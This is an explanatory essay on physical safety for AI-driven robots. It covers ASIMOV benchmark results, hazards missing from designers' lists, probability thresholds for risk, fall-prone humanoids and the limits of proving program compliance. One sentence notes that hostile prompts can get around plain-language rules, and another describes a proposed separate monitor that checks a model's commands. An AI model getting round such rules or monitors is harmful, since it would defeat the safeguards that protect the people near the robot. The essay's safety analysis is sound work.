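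Courts and legislatures have dealt with ambiguous rules for centuries. Government agencies issue detailed regulations to clarify broad statutes, judges can strike down laws that are too vague, and earlier rulings limit how later judges may read the same words. Luxi He and colleagues adapted two legal remedies for AI. The first rewrites a rule to reduce disagreement within a panel of interpreters, and the second adds instructions on how to interpret the rule, like the conventions that guide judges. In a test on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, both methods made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

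Consistency makes a robot easier to predict, but every member of a panel could agree to lock the couple in. A more precise rule, such as a ban on confining anyone without an order from a named official, would have let them reach the lobby. The same ban would also stop a robot from shutting a door to keep a toddler away from a fire. Lawmakers sometimes leave a rule open so that it can cover cases they haven't foreseen, as He and colleagues accept. That is safer in a legal system than in a lift, because someone can appeal against a bad legal reading.

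### Injuries, robot bodies and video

The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models notice physical danger and respect the limits of a particular robot. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used it to test the leading models of September 2025. It has three parts:

- **Injuries.** The model reads 319 short scenarios based on hospital reports and judges what injury is likely, how severe it would be and how a proposed action would change the risk.
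- **Constraints.** The model sees 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot, and points to objects that the robot may handle.
- **Video.** The model watches 287 generated clips, judges whether someone is about to get hurt, and estimates the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at identifying the likely injury from text. They were worse at judging actions, where the top scores were 74% for whether an action would make the situation safer or more dangerous and 66% for how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. Judging actions is the skill a robot needs most, since it has to choose what to do. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often needs a model fast enough to run on board.

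The constraint test produced the worst results. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and may not lift anything heavier. The model has to estimate weights from a picture and point only to suitable objects. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases and were particularly weak on rules about the gripper's shape and type.

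In one test, the robot's rule was not to touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section. The model's written reasoning correctly identified that section as the part to avoid, but the model misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule, so it pointed to the burning rope. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Google DeepMind robotics model on 200 examples of listing every object, marking each as allowed or forbidden, and only then answering. The trained model pointed to the metal clips in the same scene, and it had a lower violation rate than any other model they tested.

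Video was harder than text for all the model families. Accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimate of the last moment to intervene was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed in the protective separation formula, covers 1.2 metres in that time.

### Models that supervise a robot's actions

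Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 and a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. It tests a model as the supervisor of a working robot, whereas the earlier versions mostly test how a model judges a described or pictured scene. According to Parada, the new benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. If told to "bring me the big pan of soup", for example, the drink robot might correctly reply that the pan is too heavy, or ask whether the soup is still hot.

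*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new reasoning model is significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it only once the area was clear. The model also got better at finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for moving on to the next step of a task, but a cup of coffee could overflow in that time.

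*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists remaining gaps in this kind of testing. Benchmarks for cautious decisions lack faults timed to occur at a set moment and disturbances that change as the robot works. No listed benchmark for timely safety responses measures the whole delay on a real robot, from the first sign of danger to the completed stop. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a system for governing robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model's behaviour without certifying the complete robot. ASIMOV-Agentic also doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a model might correctly judge that it can carry a kettle in a care home that forbids robots to carry boiling water.

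### Agreement rates and failure rates

Jindal and colleagues hope that models will eventually meet standards such as ISO 13849, whose highest performance level, e, allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The drink robot needs that level for its protective stop. Suppose it also has to make one semantic judgement an hour, such as whether a snack is safe for a guest. With the best constitution in the first ASIMOV benchmark, the model disagreed with people on 12.3% of instructions in the ordinary mode. At that rate, the robot would make a wrong judgement about every eight hours.

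The comparison overstates the risk in some ways. Many everyday judgements are easier than the benchmark's questions, and some errors are needless refusals, like the one about the banana. Newer models also do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But even if only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the robot would exceed the limit for level e by a factor of more than 1,000.

Even a better model would be hard to prove reliable. If a model agreed with all 1,140 human labels, its true error rate could still be about one in 380. Showing that it errs less than once in ten million judgements would take about 30 million trials without a mistake, each with a reliable human label. Engineers can calculate a brake's failure rate from tests of its parts and the structure of its control system, but they have no comparable method for calculating how often a model will misapply the word "fragile".

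Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends several layers of safety. A reasoning model handles dangers that depend on meaning, while separate controllers designed for the specific robot prevent collisions and limit force. Sermanet and colleagues propose a guarded, physically separate "safety brain" that would check the main model's instructions against a constitution, much as the Asimov box does. They have not built the full system. People can get around plain-language rules with hostile prompts.

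Limits on speed and force will not stop the drink robot from handing peanuts to the woman's allergic grandson, but her family could keep nuts in a cupboard the robot cannot open.

Google DeepMind does not allow people to rely on its new reasoning model where a mistake could foreseeably injure someone. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars its use for safety-critical work, including in health care and transport. A company could use the model to plan the drink robot's errands, but it would need something else to keep the woman safe.

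## Where constraints fail in unpredictable surroundings

The company behind the drink robot could combine a risk assessment under ISO 13482, a filter on the robot's speed, and plain-language rules for the model that plans its errands. The robot could still hurt the woman. Her home may contain a hazard that nobody considered, or the robot may misjudge what is in front of it. Every trip carries some risk, so a ban on all risk would forbid every trip, and some robots are dangerous even when they stop. The company may also be unable to prove that the robot will always follow its rules. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

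### A hazard that nobody listed

In 2015, a woman in Changwon, South Korea, was asleep on her floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair. *The Guardian* reported that she had to call the emergency services to get free. The machine was picking up whatever lay on the floor, as designed. A designer who pictured people standing or sitting while it cleaned would have had no reason to write a rule about hair, but one who knew that many Koreans sleep on the floor could have foreseen the accident.

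In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) trace such gaps to the operational domain model, the description of the surroundings in which a robot is supposed to be safe. If the description leaves something out, the robot may meet situations that nobody considered during development. One example is an office robot that has no information about the dangers of blind corners or water on the floor. A person pushing a trolley would slow down for both without being told. Human operators used to fill gaps in the description with this kind of general knowledge, but an autonomous robot has no operator.

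Weld and Etzioni's planner had the same weakness. A longer list of forbidden actions would not fix it, because whether an action is dangerous often depends on the circumstances. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

A list that is complete for one place can also be incomplete for another. If a hotel sells its drink robot to a family with a toddler, every entry in the original risk assessment may still be correct, but none covers a child who pulls on the tray. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) advises buyers to define where a robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer, because the same humanoid may come under different standards in a factory and in a service job. Agility Robotics'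 *Built for the Real World* explains that the company, which makes the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, began with factories because it could check its assumptions about the people and spaces there.

Demonstrations are poor evidence that a robot is ready for a home. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. A home has children, pets, changing light and half-hidden objects. iMerit has an interest in selling data for training robots, but a demonstration without toddlers still cannot show how a robot behaves around them.

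To find more of the missing hazards, Osborne and colleagues propose a five-step method, Decision Safety Analysis:

1. List the features of the surroundings that matter to the task, such as blind corners.
2. Find each point at which the robot has to make a decision, and list its options. The office robot can continue, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait.
3. Combine each option with what is really there and with what the robot has detected.
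4. Work out which combinations could hurt someone.
5. Change the design or add safety requirements to deal with them.

The method can reveal dangers in choices that look cautious. For example, a driverless shuttle that brakes suddenly at an empty roundabout may be hit by the vehicle behind. The method also keeps the work manageable by applying guide words only to the decisions that the analysis has flagged. Osborne and colleagues found that applying them to every step of a robot's use, as in the method for finding hazards in patient-lifting robots, quickly produces too many combinations to study.

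However, the analysis starts from a description of the surroundings, and Osborne and colleagues leave it to other research to make that description complete. The best-known supplement is to keep collecting incident reports after robots are sold. Agility Robotics wants manufacturers to monitor robots in use for conditions that nobody anticipated. In Changwon, a woman's hair was caught in a robot's suction inlet. A report of that accident could lead to a guard over the inlet in the next model, but it could not have prevented her accident.

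### A rule kept in the robot's model and broken in the world

Osborne and colleagues separate understanding, such as judging whether an object is in a vehicle's path, from deciding what to do about it. Constraints apply to decisions. If the robot's understanding is wrong, it can choose an action that satisfies every rule according to its own model of the world and still hit someone.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber's software was driving in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report in 2019. The car's records showed how the software had interpreted her:

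| Seconds before impact | The software's interpretation or action |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still and outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still and outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, with a collision likely |
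| 0.2 | The car sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than three seconds, so the sensors detected her early enough. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore did not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, and for most of those five seconds it did not predict that the car would hit her.

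The software then waited another second. Its designers had built this delay into its emergency response because they feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. They also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. An omission from the designers' description of the surroundings was therefore one of several causes.

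Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. These changes address the errors the investigation found. A second safety system that works differently can also help with errors nobody has found yet. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system working, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them.

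Two systems that depend on the same kind of sensor may fail together. Osborne and colleagues mention an office robot that fails to detect a transparent door. A second camera would probably miss the glass too, but an ultrasonic sensor would receive an echo from it. Designers can also have the robot treat anything it cannot identify as a person who might move, just as the drink robot could pass every upright shape slowly.

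### When every action carries some risk

Even if the drink robot's sensors work well and its designers have listed every hazard, it has some chance of knocking the woman over whenever it moves, and she might trip over it if it stands still. A ban on every action that could harm her would therefore forbid everything the robot can do. To make the ban usable, the designers have to choose a maximum acceptable chance of harm and forbid only actions that exceed it.

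The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that an absolute ban gives contradictory advice when it relies on a probability threshold. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he is trying to kill them, but he may be innocent. An absolute ban on killing the innocent therefore needs a threshold for how likely his innocence must be before shooting him is forbidden. Jackson and Smith then added a second skier, who threatens ten other people. The probability of innocence may be just below the threshold for each skier, while the probability that at least one of them is innocent is above it. The rule then permits shooting each skier, considered separately, but forbids shooting both.

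The same thing happens with two errands. Let the threshold be 1%, and let each trip down the hallway have an independent 0.6% chance of injuring the woman. The chance of at least one injury on two trips is

1 − (1 − 0.006)² ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

A robot that checks each trip separately is allowed to make both, but it would not be allowed to if it checked the whole morning's plan, although its movements would be the same. What the robot is allowed to do therefore depends on how a programmer divides its behaviour into actions. After 100 trips, the chance of at least one injury is about 45%, even though the risk on each trip was below the threshold.

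Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person separately. If one trip endangers the woman and the other endangers her neighbour, neither faces a risk above 0.6%, so the robot may make both trips. This fits Nozick's argument that a moral theory should not add up harms to different people as if they all happened to one person. But applying the threshold to each person does not help when both trips endanger the woman, because her risk is then 1.2%. It also gives a manufacturer little guidance about a fleet. If 10,000 robots each expose a different person to a 0.6% risk, about 60 people will be injured without anyone's risk exceeding the threshold.

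A defender of thresholds could also accept, without contradiction, that the robot may make either trip but not both, just as someone with £10 can afford either of two £6 meals but not both. The comparison works when the robot plans both trips in advance, but less well once it has returned safely from the first. The £6 is gone after the first meal, whereas the first trip's risk has ended without harm, leaving only the second trip's 0.6%. A robot that decides one trip at a time would therefore make the second trip too, and so carry out a plan that the same threshold ruled out in advance.

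Engineers can largely avoid this problem by limiting risk over a period of time. ISO 13849 does this for faults by grading safety functions on their dangerous failures per hour. A robot could similarly have a daily risk budget, B, and choose trips with injury probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on such that

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ B.

The chance of at least one injury is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the trips are independent. So a robot that keeps to the budget also keeps the day's total risk below B. With a budget of 1%, the robot could still make both trips if it drove slowly enough to cut the risk of each to 0.5%. Splitting a trip in half would make almost no difference, because the risks of the halves add up to roughly the risk of the whole.

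With only a daily budget, the robot could use it all on one reckless trip, so it also needs a limit for each trip. If it has used up the budget by three o'clock, it must stay where it is even if the woman needs her medicine at four. Someone also has to choose B. The figures here are far too high for a real home, since a daily risk of 1% means an injury about every 100 days. The robot also needs good estimates of the probabilities, which it will not have if its designers missed a hazard or its sensors give wrong readings.

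### A robot that cannot safely stop

Many safety functions stop the machine, on the assumption that a stationary machine is harmless. The robot with a wall behind it was an exception, because a person could walk into the robot. A two-legged robot has a more basic problem because it may fall over without power.

A robot can stand without power only if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet or wheels. A drink robot with a wide wheeled base always meets this condition on level ground. A walking robot often does not, and stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints and taking steps. According to an IEEE report on standards for humanoid robots (2025), a humanoid is not necessarily safe even when all its joints are braked and its power is off.

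If a robot of height L toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres per second, roughly 20 times the limit of 0.34 metres per second that the contact model gave for the drink robot. Real robots bend as they fall, so their speeds will differ, but padding alone could not make such a fall safe.

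Agility Robotics found that its own safety equipment had introduced a new hazard. It had connected its robot Digit to an external safety controller, and Digit fell over when communication between them failed. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to rest. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the resulting fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

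These changes were not enough to guarantee people's safety, so Agility Robotics also kept its robots behind barriers. Its new model, Digit 5, which stops or sits when people come near, is meant to work without barriers. It gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann describes it dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it has less far to fall, but the robot needs power and a moment's warning to kneel.

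The company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by September 2026. Digit's safety controller is supposed to reach performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even 65,000 hours without such a failure would show only that the rate was probably below one in about 22,000 hours. Most of those hours also came from earlier models behind barriers. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

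IEEE suggests classifying robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every part at once |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take the energy out of its movements |
| 2 | Curls up to cover its dangerous parts, whatever is nearby |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone |

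Some robots at level 3 would also keep enough power in their joints to finish the movement after the main supply failed. But a level 3 response depends on the robot's perception. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed still.

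Level 4 avoids the need for a quick decision but rules out many useful movements. A humanoid handing the woman a cup would normally lean towards her. At level 4, it would have to keep its weight back as it reached out, so that it would fall away from her if its power failed.

Manufacturers also lack an accepted way to show that a balancing robot is safe enough. IEEE found no standard tests for the functions that keep a robot upright. Failures per hour is a poor measure of these functions because the chance of a fall depends on the floor, the load and what the robot is doing, and a robot can fall when no part has broken. IEEE instead recommends measuring how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks. Designers cannot eliminate the risk of a fall, so they would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

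An ISO committee is writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots with any number of legs and balancing robots on wheels. The draft defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so a manufacturer cannot assume that switching one off makes it safe. In its published proposal for the project, BSI explained that the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address the hazards of such robots.

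The draft also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a planned second part will cover the integration of robots into particular workplaces. For other places, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The first edition of ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to minimise the risk of a robot overturning or falling, but, as IEEE points out, it relies on two stability standards for wheelchairs, which do not deal with machines that take steps. The draft would therefore not cover a humanoid that brought the woman her tea, and ISO 13482 would suit it poorly.

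ISO 25785-1 was still unpublished in late 2026. ISO's catalogue listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage before the wider vote by national standards bodies. Automation World reported in July 2025 that it should be finished within four years, and Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that ISO had not announced a publication date. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so manufacturers of walking robots will probably have to demonstrate compliance with its safety requirements without a harmonised standard for those robots. Sárosi found a similar delay in the research literature, where work on key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

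The simplest remedy for the drink robot is to keep its wheels and wide base, since it does not need legs to cross a hallway. Robots that need legs should have enough reserve power to sit or kneel, and enough clear space around them for a fall. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that companies define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot that loses permission to continue has a suitable way to finish. A humanoid carrying hot tea, for example, might put down the cup, step back and sit before switching off.

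### Proving that a robot will always comply

The company might avoid some of these accidents by proving, before the robot goes on sale, that its software will always obey the rules, but a mathematical result from November 2026 limits what such proofs can do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. Every approval or refusal must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook of this kind can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.

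The result differs between prohibitions and duties to respond:

| Rule | Can evidence always confirm a breach? | Can evidence always confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Always eventually respond | No | No |

A rule might say that the drink robot must never enter the bathroom. If the robot ever breaks this rule, anyone who watches for long enough will see it, and a single recording is enough to prove it. But even if the robot has stayed out for 1,000 days, it might still go in tomorrow. An engineer can often find out whether it ever will by reading the code, but no method works for every program. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop.

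Pérez-Acle illustrates the difficulty with a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. Mathematicians had not proved or disproved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote, so nobody could certify the program as safe, even though it is short and readable.

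An observer can never confirm that the robot has broken or kept a rule that it must eventually respond to every call for help. The robot might still respond to an unanswered call, and even if it has answered every call so far, it might ignore the next one. Pérez-Acle connects this to the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law, which is harder to certify than the ban on injuring people because it imposes a duty to act.

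The inaction clause does not match the mathematical rule exactly, because a rescue that comes too late is already a failure. Designers can make the duty easier to check by adding a deadline. If the robot must call for help within 60 seconds of a fall, an observer can confirm a breach in the 61st second. Evidence still cannot confirm compliance for every robot program and every future fall, but the deadline makes the duty no harder to check than a prohibition.

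The theorem applies to programs that can perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory. If the rule covers only a fixed number of steps, a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it breaks the rule. This always works in principle, but in the worst cases a checker that is never wrong will need about as long as the program itself.

Designers can also restrict which programs they accept. The Linux operating system's verifier accepts small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Such caution can exclude many safe systems. Pérez-Acle examined every possible system of a simple kind with three, four or five states. A crude test that accepted only systems with no forbidden action anywhere never admitted an unsafe one, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

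The theorem casts doubt on whether one set of tests could certify every program a robot might run, including those an AI model writes while the robot is working. Many robot controllers are restricted enough for exact proofs, so the theorem does not undermine results such as those of Bremner and colleagues.

The theorem also does not show that unsafe programs usually escape detection. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million randomly generated programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed about 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results suggest that the worst cases are rare unless someone writes them deliberately, but they do not give a failure rate for robots, because random programs are not robot software.

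Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements, where possible, so that a visible action shows the robot has complied. For example, a company could require the robot to test its brakes before it first moves, and one recording would be enough to prove it did. But many important rules cannot be written this way, since no single action shows that a robot will never knock anyone over.

A successful proof would not solve the other problems in this section. The theorem covers a precisely defined forbidden operation, but whether a robot's action causes harm depends on who is in the hallway.

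### Would a goal-based robot do better?

A goal-based robot does not need a risk threshold. It would count a 0.6% chance of knocking the woman over as a small loss on each trip, and two trips would count as twice that loss whether a programmer assessed them separately or together. Its designers would instead have to choose the right penalty for a fall.

A goal-based program can still choose an action when no safe state exists. A humanoid robot, for example, cannot stay standing without power, however it is programmed. If it were about to fall in a crowded room, a goal-based program would choose the direction with the lowest expected injury, whereas a strict ban on falling near people would leave no permitted action. Designers can give a constrained robot a similar ability by adding a ranked list of fallback actions.

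Both kinds of robot would fail if they met a hazard missing from the designers' list. A vacuum cleaner that scored its actions by the dirt it collected would also have sucked up the sleeping woman's hair. A general penalty for injuring people might have prevented this, but only if the machine could predict that hair near its inlet would lead to an injury. With the same prediction, a general ban would have worked equally well.

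Misperception would also cause both constraints and programs that weigh expected harm to fail. In Tempe, a program that weighed expected harm would have used the same false prediction that the object was standing still outside the car's path, and would have calculated almost no expected harm from driving on. It could have done better by allowing a 5% chance that the unknown object was a person about to step into the road, but a constraint on risk could have used that 5% as well.

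The limits on proof also apply to goal-based robots. Pérez-Acle's theorem extends to any rule that permits some programs and forbids others based on their visible behaviour, including a requirement always to bring about the best available result. Breaches of that requirement are also harder to detect. An inspector can confirm from one recording that a robot entered the bathroom, but to confirm that it chose a worse action than it could have, the inspector would also need to know what every other action would have led to.
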